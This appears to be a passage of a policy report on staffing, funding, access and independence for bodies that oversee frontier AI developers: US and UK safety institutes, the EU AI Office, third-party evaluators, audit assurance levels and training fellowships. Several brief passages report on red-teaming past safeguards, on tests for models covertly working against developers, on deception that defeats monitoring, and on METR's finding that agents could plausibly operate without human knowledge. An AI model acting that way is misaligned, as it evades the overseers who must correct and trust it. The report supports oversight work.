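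The agreement between $84 million, Obernolte's $100 million and AISI's $88 million offers limited reassurance because the figures aren't independent. IFP compared its staffing estimates with AISI's, and Obernolte had already written $100 million into an earlier draft bill. IFP also calculates that CAISI would get $850 million if the US spent the same share of its government budget as the UK does. That figure reflects the size of the American budget more than the amount of work, because testing a model doesn't cost ten times as much in a country that spends ten times as much.

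CAISI has had problems besides money. In April 2026, the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. In May, the Department of Commerce took down a web page about CAISI's testing agreements with three companies. In June, Transformer reports, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. On 30 June, Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports of this and asked them to let CAISI publish again.

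*Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), from Senator Ted Budd's office, also points to a shift of work to other agencies. The executive order of 2 June directed the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. Total federal capacity may therefore have grown while CAISI lost influence. However, outsiders can't check classified results, and a company in another country can't use them to protect itself.

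In October, Trump added another body, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and keep the US in the lead. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that the force answers directly to him and his chief of staff. Its four leaders are the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. None of them works for CAISI, which is two levels down in the Commerce Department and has no statutory mandate. Without a change in the law, the force could use CAISI as its testing laboratory or take over CAISI's role as the companies' main contact in government.

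### Why posts are hard to fill

Governments can't match what AI companies pay. Top companies offer packages worth more than a million dollars a year to technical staff, while the EU's AI Office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 in 2025. EU officials pay little tax, so the gap in take-home pay is somewhat smaller. Pay for lawyers and policy officers was about €4,100 to €8,600 a month, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Job Opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy Backgrounds* (2024). That is competitive with many legal jobs, so staff shortages should be worst among people who can test models.

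AISI has over three times as many staff as CAISI, mainly because it has almost six times the money. Pay does not explain the difference, since the top of AISI's scale is worth about $195,000, almost exactly the salary that IFP uses for CAISI. Many AISI employees turned down far better offers to do what some of them call a "tour of duty". Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, used the same phrase when he told Congress how CAISI should recruit. A government that relies on such people can hire good specialists but must expect to replace them every few years.

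Paying market rates would cost little compared with the potential fines. Paying 36 evaluators $1 million each would cost $36 million a year, while Christoph calculates that the maximum fine for a company of Alphabet's size would exceed €9 billion. The obstacle is the EU's fixed pay scale, which applies to all its officials. AISI's allowance is one way around such a scale, although even £145,000 is far below what its staff could earn elsewhere.

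Slow hiring loses some of the people who would accept the pay. Recruitment to the AI Office takes several months, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit working on technology risks, told Transformer that some candidates took other jobs while they waited. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still vacant the following autumn. The Commission has since appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor. The 40 new jobs will open up to 17 months after the enforcement powers began, and the Commission reserves the right to postpone or cancel them depending on negotiations over the EU's next long-term budget.

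The AI Office also has fewer people to choose from, because it can hire only EU citizens and is under pressure to balance nationalities. A European Commission (2026) vacancy notice refers to a list of underrepresented countries and gives six years as the general limit for fixed-term staff. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that few AI experts are European and that many of those prefer the US, London or Paris to Brussels. Waiving the citizenship rule for technical posts might therefore help more than adding posts under the existing rules.

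Security clearances impose a similar limit where the work is secret. American clearances are generally open only to citizens, so moving tests from CAISI to the NSA excludes many foreign researchers who could have done them. The UK's lower-level counter-terrorist check normally requires three years' residence, and AISI has said it prefers candidates who are eligible for it. AISI's openness to foreigners may therefore help recent arrivals less. But clearance also lets staff compare a model's answers with secret information about weapons or cyberattacks.

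When government bodies hire from each other, one fills a post and the other gains a vacancy, so their combined capacity stays the same. At least two people left the AI Office for AISI in 2025, while Friederike Grosse-Holz had moved from AISI to the AI Office. AISI has also recruited from companies, including a chief scientist from Google DeepMind and a chief technology officer from OpenAI. These recruits know how developers work, but a regulator has to ask whether they still own shares in their former employer. Hogarth sold his stake in Anthropic after he joined AISI.

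Political change has affected the three bodies differently. Rishi Sunak, a Conservative prime minister, created AISI in 2023, and the Labour government that took office the next year kept it and increased its funding. CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, got a new name and a narrower mission in 2025, and lost a director after only days in the job. According to Transformer, the bill to give CAISI a legal basis would make it more stable, which might help it recruit. The bill would also make CAISI harder to abolish, but a president could still ignore CAISI's findings.

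### What a headcount leaves out

AISI's technical staff, the AI Office's two enforcement units and about 33 people at CAISI add up to a little over 200. That is within the earlier estimate of 80 to 400 public staff for six frontier developers, but the total combines three governments that duplicate some of each other's work, and none of them has close to 200 such staff of its own.

Official totals also omit people who contribute part of their time. ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026) reports that the Commission has appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts for two-year terms. If each gave ten days a year, they would add the equivalent of three full-time staff. They could matter more than this number suggests, because the panel can trigger an investigation by formally warning the AI Office of a systemic risk, and the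 office can appoint panel members to carry out evaluations.

A headcount also doesn't show whether officials have the legal power to act. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarises a New York Times article on why the Hugging Face attack was difficult for the AI Office. The attack began in a test of OpenAI's models, and the AI Act generally exempts testing before release. Two hundred more officials might have helped to argue that the exemption did not apply, but they could not have changed it, because that takes legislation.

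Officials may also hesitate to use powers they clearly have. After the Commission announced a fine of €890 million for Google under a different law, Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that researchers and campaigners urged the Commission to use its new AI powers with confidence despite this pressure. If the Commission holds back for fear of a trade dispute, the evidence that extra evaluators produce may not lead to more enforcement.

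Two offices of the same size can also focus on different risks. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Dagens PS that the Commission shouldn't spend all its enforcement resources on hacking and loss of control just because those make headlines. An office with 40 security specialists could be well staffed for security failures but have nobody to examine discrimination or manipulation.

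### Can a small team with good access do better?

AISI's results are the best evidence that expertise and access matter more than staff size. Davies's team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. In April, AISI was the only government body outside the US with access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and it published findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. The AI Office did not get the model then, although it had more staff than AISI's technical team and would soon have the legal power to demand access. The EU's separate cybersecurity agency was later offered access.

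But AISI is a poor example of a small team, because it has the largest technical staff of the three. Its reputation for expertise may be one reason companies give it access, so its size and its access are hard to separate. AISI says on its website that it has privileged access to companies' development approaches, but The New York Times reports that AISI's researchers don't learn how the leading models were trained. Both could be true if companies share their general methods but not the details. A team that sees only the finished model can find a way past the model's safeguards but may be unable to tell whether training taught the model to hide something.

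CAISI is closer to the kind of small expert team the argument is about. Its staff include Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, and Transformer describes its technical talent as some of the strongest in Washington. It also seems to have tested Anthropic's models a few days before the administration forced them offline, but the results appear to have had little influence on that decision. The developers' reports on GPT-5.6 and on Claude Mythos and Fable credit AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. CAISI may have reported findings privately, but its skill and access didn't give it much visible influence.

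The case for small teams is strongest when the task is to find one serious flaw in one model. One successful attack proves that the flaw exists, so additional testers add little after that. Showing that a model has no serious flaws takes much more work, and so does checking many companies at once. On 29 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, including one set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data (Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026)). If two people spent a week on each company's reply, the work would take about 2,400 hours, or one and a half full-time staff for a year. A small office can manage that once a year, but it could not do so after every model update and also run its own tests.

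The AI Office can now fine a developer that refuses to open a model for evaluation, a power that AISI and CAISI lack. Its first requests were only for documents and information. Voss, who had called for 200 staff, said in the autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. An early evaluation of a frontier model by the existing safety unit would test his view better than hiring another 40 employees, because it would show how much 36 to 40 people can do when the developer has to cooperate.

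## Third-party evaluators: size, money and independence

A government body that can't hire enough evaluators can buy help from outside. The AI Office, for example, has contracted METR to advise it on assessing the risk that people lose control of AI. Few organisations can do such work, and they are tiny compared with the companies they would audit.

### Who could audit a frontier developer

METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC (2026). Its website lists 25 technical staff and seven in operations, besides its leaders and policy staff. In August it announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months, more than five times its total contributions in 2024. The Institute for Progress's estimates for CAISI imply a cost of about $450,000 per person per year, including overheads and computing. At that rate, $71 million would support 50 people for about three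 years.

| Organisation | Staff | Funding | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Under 50 | $71 million in commitments, 2026 | Assesses whether developers could lose control of their AI |
| Apollo Research | At least 6 | – | Tests whether models covertly work against their developers |
| Transluce | – | – | Examines developers' own alignment tests |
| AVERI | 14 planned | $7.5 million by January 2026 | Develops standards and policy for audits |
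| Irregular | – | $80 million, September 2025 | Builds hacking tests for developers |
| Vals AI | About 30, up from 8 | $40 million, August 2026 | Measures how well models do industry tasks |

Fortune's report on the launch of AVERI is the source for the figures on that organization, a nonprofit that Miles Brundage founded to promote AI auditing. TechCrunch reported Irregular's funding round. The six people counted for Apollo are only its team at OpenAI, so its full staff is larger.

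Half of these organisations would add little to the number of frontier auditors. AVERI doesn't plan to do audits itself. Irregular sells tests to the developers. Vals AI's benchmarks help a bank or law firm choose a model but don't show whether the developer's security works. Assuming Apollo and Transluce each have 15 to 40 technical staff, they and METR have 55 to 105 in total. SecureBio, Faculty and a few others would add some specialists.

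A much larger industry tests AI products for the businesses that use them. In *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology estimated that 524 firms in the UK sold AI assurance, meaning services that measure and communicate how trustworthy an AI system is. They employed about 12,570 people and contributed about £1 billion to the economy. Only 84 of the firms specialised in AI assurance.

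Most of these firms do a different job from auditing AI developers. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* gives the example of a carmaker worried that an AI navigation assistant might distract drivers. No standard test existed, so the evaluator had to work out with the carmaker what counted as safe and then build a test for it. That takes more knowledge of driving than of how the model was trained, and the carmaker couldn't give the evaluator access to the model's training anyway. An auditor of the developer needs that access and has to look for dangers that no customer has asked about.

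The two fields could still help each other. Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, argues that traditional auditors understand evidence and independence, while AI researchers understand how the systems fail, and that few people know both. Retraining 1 per cent of the British assurance workforce for frontier audits would add about 125 people, more than the three main evaluators' estimated technical staff. But Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that clients can't tell which providers are competent, and that he would build accreditation first.

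### Four levels of assurance

The number of auditors the world needs depends on how certain an audit has to be. Brundage and colleagues designed their four AI Assurance Levels partly to prevent what they call abstraction errors, in which an auditor examines one part of a company correctly but draws the wrong conclusion about the whole. For example, an auditor might find that a company's public chatbot is safe without examining a riskier version that the company runs internally with fewer safeguards and wider permissions.

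| Level | Length | What the auditor can see | What the auditor can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, through the same kind of interface as a customer, and some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
| 2: moderate | Months | Parts of the inner workings of key systems, samples of training logs, records of decisions, and staff in several departments | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud |
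| 3: high | Several years | Every model's inner workings, and any process, decision or relevant employee | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4: very high | Continuous | All of that, plus tamper-evident records, the hardware and short-notice inspections | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

At level 1, the auditor runs private tests, tries to get past the safeguards and interviews a few key people, but largely takes the company's word for the rest. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first audits at this level.

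At level 2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. She repeats a sample of the developer's tests to see whether it ran them as described, and checks that the model she examined is the one customers get. She also compares written rules with what staff say happens. This can expose carelessness and selective reporting of good results, though she still assumes the developer isn't trying to deceive her.

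Level 3 drops most of that trust. Auditors watch major training runs and releases as they happen and account for the company's computing, so that a large undisclosed training run would show up as a gap. Level 4 is for cases where even well-resourced cheating must fail, such as checking that the US and China are keeping to an agreement on AI. Several independently selected teams would verify the chips themselves, and employees could earn a bounty for reporting hidden computing.

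The top two levels aren't feasible yet, mainly because an auditor can't be sure that she has seen everything. Someone can switch off a safeguard in moments or carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick. To detect this, auditors would need reliable accounts of computing use and records that the company can't alter, and the tools for providing them are immature. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, has tested a secure environment for evaluations with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems not in commercial use. Wider access also gives thieves more people to target, so developers have a legitimate reason to resist it until security improves.

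Level 3 also requires that someone other than the audited company pay the auditor, which is an organisational condition rather than a technical one. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon. The agreements OpenAI signed in November run for weeks or months and cover selected material, so early 2027 now looks optimistic for level 3, at least for OpenAI.

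### How staff needs rise with the level

Brundage and colleagues estimate what an audit costs at each level, with "very high uncertainty", but not how many people it takes. Dividing their costs by $450,000 per person per year gives a rough headcount. For levels 3 and 4, they say only "several million dollars annually", interpreted in the table as $3 million to $6 million.

| Level | Cost of one engagement | Full-time equivalents | One engagement a year at each of six companies |
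|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $300,000 to $600,000 | 0.7 to 1.3 | 4 to 8 |
| 2 | $1 million or more | 2.2 or more | 13 or more |
| 3 or 4 | $3 million to $6 million a year | 7 to 13 | 40 to 80 |

Apollo's team of six at OpenAI, which amounts to two full-time equivalents, fits the level 2 estimate. METR's six people at Anthropic would amount to six full-time equivalents if they stayed all year. That is almost the minimum for level 3, but they have far fewer powers than level 3 requires, so the estimates for the top levels are probably too low. At level 4, six companies would need 120 to 240 auditors if three separate teams each did the full work.

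If a rule required a level 1 audit of every new model instead of every company, 30 models a year would take 20 to 40 people, more than the minimum for auditing six whole companies at level 2. A legislature with a limited supply of auditors might therefore get more from one thorough audit of each company than from a quick check of each release, as long as substantial changes to a model trigger another review.

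These cost estimates come from people with an interest in the market, since the paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce. Automation could reduce the costs, but Brundage and colleagues expect that auditors may need to spend more on computing as the stakes rise, which could cancel out the saving.

### How the supply could grow

No existing organisation has all the expertise a full audit needs, so Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor take responsibility for the whole audit and subcontract the parts it can't do itself. For example, a large accounting firm could manage the work while specialists test the model for biological dangers. This would allow people who know only part of the job to contribute, but it would also create some confusion about who is responsible for a mistake.

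They also want an accreditation programme with a basic tier and endorsements for specialities such as biosecurity. They see academic researchers, including graduate students, as a particularly promising group to train, because many already have the technical skills and could benefit from the income. People without accreditation could fill narrow technical roles and learn on the job.

Legal risk could stop new firms from entering. An auditor who earns $1 million from an engagement could be sued by a developer whose share price fell after an unfavorable report, or by people harmed by a model that passed. Brundage and colleagues suggest a "safe harbor" that would legally protect auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice. The protection has to be narrow, because a broad one could leave victims with nobody to sue. Brown would add insurance designed for the profession.

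Demand for audits can also grow too quickly. If a law requires more audits than competent people can do, audit firms will cut corners. Brundage and colleagues therefore want public reports, at least quarterly, on the amount and quality of audit capacity, so that insurers, government buyers and legislators can set requirements that auditors can meet.

### Licensed verifiers

Who hires the auditor matters as much as how many auditors there are. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, later an adviser on California's November report, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark proposed that government set the safety outcomes it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy the services of one of these regulators. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and government could revoke the licence of any that failed.

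Fathom has promoted a voluntary version since June 2025. A developer that joined would need certification from a licensed verifier and would get partial protection from lawsuits in return, much like the incentive California's legislature removed from SB 813. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that licensing prevents verifiers from becoming so dependent on the big developers that they "start rubber-stamping stuff". CNBC reports that Fathom helped draft the FRONTIER Act, which includes licensed verifiers, and that Connecticut and Virginia have also taken steps towards them.

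In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl argues that competition would push verifiers towards speed and low cost. He compares them with the credit rating agencies, which also had official approval. A buyer of a building wants it to meet the fire code, he writes, but a buyer of AI may prefer a lightly checked product because much of the harm would fall on other people. Verifiers would then do the minimum that government required, and penalties may come too late or be too small to deter them. The accountants for FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a fine of $745,000. Scholl also points out that Fathom's verifiers, unlike Hadfield and Clark's private regulators, could penalise a developer only by dropping it as a client.

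Some invented numbers illustrate his objection. Suppose a strict verifier has a 30 per cent chance of losing a client worth $5 million a year, for an expected loss of $1.5 million. A lenient verifier keeps the client but, if caught, loses a licence worth $20 million. Leniency pays as long as the chance of getting caught is below 7.5 per cent. The rating agencies' chance of getting caught was far below that for years.

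The example also suggests a remedy, which is to have a second auditor repeat some audits with the same access. Brundage and colleagues want their auditor of auditors to arrange this. If one audit in ten were repeated and lenient audits could be reliably recognised, auditors would no longer gain from leniency, and the checks would require only about a tenth more audit staff. The difficult part is recognising leniency when competent auditors still disagree about methods.

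Assigning verifiers at random would remove the incentive more directly, because a developer couldn't choose a lenient one. Scholl objects that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to produce better methods. That is true if every verifier gets the same share of the work. But a regulator could assign more audits to verifiers whose findings others had reproduced, so they would compete on accuracy. The regulator would need staff who can judge the results.

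### Paying auditors without owning them

Anthropic directly pays the evaluators it has brought in from Faculty, Accenture's AI business. It has said publicly that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation and that the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources". In a pooled system, developers would pay into a common fund and someone else would choose the auditors. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, also supports the idea, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

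METR is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies. It also bars gifts from employees of frontier developers, although it accepts free use of the developers' models. AVERI's donors, by contrast, included current and former employees of frontier companies, though not executives, Fortune reported at its launch. There is no common rule on which donations an evaluator may accept, so readers of an audit have to look up each organisation's policy.

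Accounting's independence rules are hard to apply to an industry with so few clients. Accountants often consider a firm's independence threatened when one client supplies more than 10 or 15 per cent of its fees. A firm that audited only the six companies in the White House accord would get an average of almost 17 per cent of its fees from each, so it could not keep them all below 15 per cent. It would need other customers, and consulting for AI users could create new conflicts of interest.

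Cooling-off periods, which make people wait before moving between a developer and an auditor, reduce the supply of auditing staff. If ten people a year leave developers to become auditors, a two-year wait keeps 20 out at any time, a large number in a field with perhaps 100. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees work on narrow technical questions in the meantime, under a lead auditor with no shares in the company. They would let the rest of the team hold some shares if the auditor disclosed it, because a ban would exclude many of the people who know the subject.

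These remedies all deal with money, but an auditor can also depend on a company for access, even if it is funded by donations, as METR is. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Access also depends on employees who are willing to talk. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also been involved in it.

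OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It called this a "significant breach of trust" and denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). It also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation (Zvi, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*).

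The researchers say the reasons were a pretext. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but not what he had done wrong. He says talking to METR was his job, and he believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* describes a letter in which the three say that they acted within the working norms of the time, and that Wang told an executive when she accidentally opened a sensitive email.

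Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI's statements don't identify the information or the conduct. A company has to be able to punish leaks, and it may have legal reasons to keep the details private. But Balesni says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak and worry that the company will search their phones for messages to outsiders. Whoever is right, an evaluator who relies on staff to point out what she has missed will learn less if they are afraid to talk.

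Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut off METR. Instead, OpenAI signed up METR and three other organisations on 16 November. OpenAI had also said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included keeping its commitment to outside evaluators.

### What the November contracts allow

OpenAI began defining the assessors' work well before it chose them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that in September it published four areas for assessment and seven principles. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. This delay is normal for security flaws, which attackers could otherwise use, but it becomes a problem if the company can also decide what the assessor looks for.

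The contracts give OpenAI considerable control. OpenAI often approves each member of the assessment team and chooses which employees the team may speak to, according to Mother Jones. Assessors can ask to speak to more people. If an employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list contacts the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, Boise State Public Radio reports. Apollo's terms, which Zvi quotes, let it publish information based on what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

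Transluce has six weeks and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It should see how test results influence release decisions during a second assessment, which will last about eight weeks in early 2027. METR is examining a single training run, although it had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour. Zvi also points out that none of the four organisations is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which is a central part of a level 2 audit. Apollo's engagement is long enough for a level 2 audit, but the programme as a whole is too narrow.

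In OpenAI's defense, Lama Ahmad, who leads this work there, says assessors are getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which are more formal than the arrangements METR had in August. However, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. A company that a developer has tried to buy is an awkward choice as an independent assessor, even if its research is excellent.

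### People, money, access or independence?

METR's fundraising shows that donors will now pay for frontier evaluation, and Vals AI's fundraising shows that investors will pay for simpler kinds. Evaluators still lack dependable income that no developer controls, especially for ongoing work. A pooled fund could provide it fairly cheaply. Even at $6 million each, level 3 audits of six companies would cost $36 million a year.

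There are enough people for a small programme. Level 2 audits of the six companies would occupy about 13 of the estimated 55 to 105 technical staff at METR, Apollo and Transluce, or a few more if the audits cost more than the minimum. METR did similarly broad work in the spring. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), it got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start operating on a small scale without human knowledge.

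The tightest constraint on evaluators at present is that developers can refuse or narrow their access, and this is also where evaluators most lack independence. More money or staff cannot secure guaranteed access, as METR's reduced scope at OpenAI shows. An auditor could get it through a law like the one that lets the AI Office demand access to a model, or through a licence that developers had to honour. Auditors would then soon be in short supply. Level 3 audits of six companies, with one in ten repeated, would need 44 to 88 auditors, which is most of the people who now do this work.

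## Training programmes and the supply of qualified people

Another 50 or 100 auditors would be easy to find if anyone who builds AI could do the job. CSET (2026), a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates that about 519,000 people in the United States were designing, training or deploying AI systems in March 2026, excluding those who only use AI tools in other work. It used a classifier to identify such jobs in advertisements, then estimated the workforce from a database of employee profiles. Employers advertised about 331,000 of these jobs in 2025. Even 400 public overseers, the top of the earlier estimate for six frontier developers, would be fewer than one in a thousand of the 519,000.

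Europe's pool is smaller but still large compared with the number of posts. Interface's *Talent in, Talent out* (2026) puts the number of AI researchers and engineers in Germany alone at over 17,000. That is more than 400 for each of the roughly 40 posts the EU's AI Office plans to open in 2027. However, only about half of Germany's AI workforce took a first degree there, so some will lack the EU citizenship the Office requires.

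Most people in these pools make systems work for a living, and few have practised checking a company's claims about a system. The number of people who already work on AI safety is much smaller. A September 2025 count came to about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with 620 in technical work at 68 organisations and 489 in governance, policy and advocacy at 45. The compiler found the organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated the number of AI safety staff from their websites. The technical figure was about twice the compiler's estimate for 2022.

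These numbers are rough. One research group said it had about 18 technical staff, not the ten listed, and the count misses many Chinese groups and academics who don't call their work AI safety. It probably also overstates the staff at some broad institutes where only a few people study advanced AI.

Most of the 1,100 people don't do oversight. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce are listed with 65 people between them, and the British, European and American government bodies with 135. These 200 people are 18 per cent of the total. The rest mostly do research, policy analysis or advocacy.

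### How people reach each role

Judges follow a long-established path through the legal profession. People in the other four roles usually combine an earlier career with some AI training, often gained on the job. The times in the table are rough estimates, and those given "from school" include a first degree.

| Role | Earlier career | Added training | Clearance or licence | From school | For an experienced professional |
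|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute staff | Machine learning, security or biology | Fellowship or supervised testing | Clearance for secret work | 5–8 years | 3–12 months |
| Auditors | Machine learning, security or financial audit | Supervised audits, rules on independence | No general licence yet | 5–8 years | 6–18 months |
| Regulators | Law, inspection or engineering | The statute, agency procedure, how AI systems work | Often citizenship, sometimes clearance | 6–9 years | 6–12 months |
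| Investigators | Digital forensics or accident investigation | Reading agents' records | Depends on the case | 8–12 years | 6–12 months |
| Judges | Law | Short courses on AI evidence | Appointment or election | 12 years or more | Days or weeks |

Most of the time it takes to produce a judge or senior investigator is taken up by their earlier career. In England and Wales, for example, most judicial posts require at least five or seven years of legal experience, so the judges who hear AI cases in 2030 will nearly all be people who are already lawyers. New training programmes can affect the supply of institute staff and auditors by then, but for judges and senior investigators they can only add to the knowledge of people who are already experienced.

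Entry to governance work is less formal. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track* is open to people from government, academia, industry and civil society and has no fixed requirements, though relevant graduate study or work experience helps. Government experience may be harder to replace. In late 2025, MATS, a nonprofit that runs a research fellowship in AI safety, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. The interviewees described technically strong candidates who didn't know which agencies exist or how officials make policy, and thought people learn this by working in government rather than by reading about it. This evidence is tentative because few of the interviews covered governance and MATS has an interest in what employers want from fellowships.

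### What the research fellowships produce

Fellowships are the main organised way into technical AI safety work. A MATS fellow spends about three months on a project with an experienced researcher, in Berkeley, London or remotely. MATS says it has trained 446 fellows over four years, and that about 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, 600 reached the last stage and 120 received offers (MATS, 2026). *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* reports that the acceptance rate fell from 33 per cent in summer 2022 to 4.3 per cent in summer 2025. Pivotal, a smaller fellowship, accepts about 3 per cent of applicants.

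These programmes probably turn away many capable people. MATS analysed its own selection process and found that a standard coding test predicted who got in but not how mentors later rated them. Everything in the applications together explained 8 to 34 per cent of the differences in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort. Some of the weak prediction is to be expected, because only admitted fellows receive ratings and they already resemble each other. Still, a programme that selects this imprecisely could probably admit more people without much loss of quality, if it had enough mentors.

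MATS says that about 80 per cent of its alumni work in AI safety or security. *Where do AI safety fellows go?* gives the same figure for more than 600 current fellows and alumni of nine fellowships, but it used AI tools and quick personal judgments to decide who counted. MATS's 2025 alumni survey (MATS 2026) is less useful because its 123 replies came mostly from the more engaged and successful alumni, and its results are inconsistent. The table shows 83 to 100 per cent of each cohort at AI safety organisations, while the summary gives 50 to 80 per cent or more.

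These figures are not completion rates, and they don't show how many fellows went into oversight or how many would have entered the field anyway. If 80 per cent of the 120 people offered places stay in the field and divide among employers in the same proportions as its existing staff, about 17 will work for an evaluator or a government body. MATS has run three cohorts a year since autumn 2026. At 120 people each, these would supply about 50 such people a year, almost as many as the three evaluators had in the 2025 count.

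But evaluators and governments have to compete for staff with the companies they oversee. Anthropic runs its own fellowship and reports that more than 40 per cent of the first cohort joined the company full time. OpenAI began a pilot fellowship in September 2026. Fellows who join these companies may do valuable safety work, but they cannot independently audit their employer, and they may face a cooling-off period if they leave to become auditors.

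A shortage of mentors also limits how fast the field can grow. MATS needs about 100 mentors for a cohort of 120. If each gives one day a week for 12 weeks, a cohort takes 1,200 days of senior researchers' time, equivalent to six people working full time for a year. Employers told MATS that they also had too few senior staff to supervise juniors, so they mainly hired people who could already work alone. By one rough estimate, research fellowships of all kinds will produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, about twice as many as the whole field employed a year earlier. Most of them cannot find a job in the field unless it grows very quickly.

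### Getting technologists into government

Policy fellowships give specialists the government experience they lack by placing them in public offices. The best known in the United States is the Horizon Fellowship, which sends experts in AI, biotechnology and other technologies to federal agencies, Congress and think tanks for up to two years, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Horizon's job advertisement *Senior Program Associate, Accelerator Fellowship* (2026) reports more than 80 fellows since 2022 and another 35 in 2026.

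Horizon also claims a 100 per cent placement rate, but this counts placements in host offices, not permanent jobs afterwards. According to its advertisement, a "large majority" of alumni stay in policy and public service, but it gives no number. Even if all 35 fellows in the 2026 cohort worked on AI, those at think tanks or congressional offices would mostly write policy rather than enforce it.

The federal government's scheme is much larger. Tech Force aims to recruit 1,000 people, mostly early in their careers, into two-year technology jobs (Federal News Network, *OPM releases first round of Tech Force candidates*, 2026). By late May it had hired about 200 (FedScoop, *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program*, 2026). The gap is not explained by a lack of candidates, because on 2 June the head of the federal personnel office told agencies that 1,829 vetted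 technology candidates were ready to hire, some from Tech Force and some from a cybersecurity scholarship scheme (Kupor, *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions*, 2026). Tech Force was only beginning to bring people in, so the gap may have narrowed since.

Who employs the recruits could affect how quickly agencies get staff. LawAI's *US Tech Force* describes two earlier schemes. In the US Digital Corps, one agency hired the recruits and lent them to others. For the Presidential Management Fellows, the personnel office chose finalists, but each agency made its own hiring decisions. A small body like CAISI might find it easier to borrow an engineer than to run its own recruitment.

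Tech Force's first lists were for software and data engineers, who would need further training to test frontier models or question a developer's risk assessment. If that training took six months, an agency would get 18 months of useful work before the two-year term ended. A scheme with short terms therefore needs a way to keep the best people, or the agency would spend a quarter of each term on training.

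### Should auditors need a certificate?

In other professions, certificates help clients judge who is competent. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) examines whether they could do the same for AI assurance. The study, by Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy & Technology, draws on interviews with 15 people who audit AI, evaluate models, work on technical standards or run training and certification.

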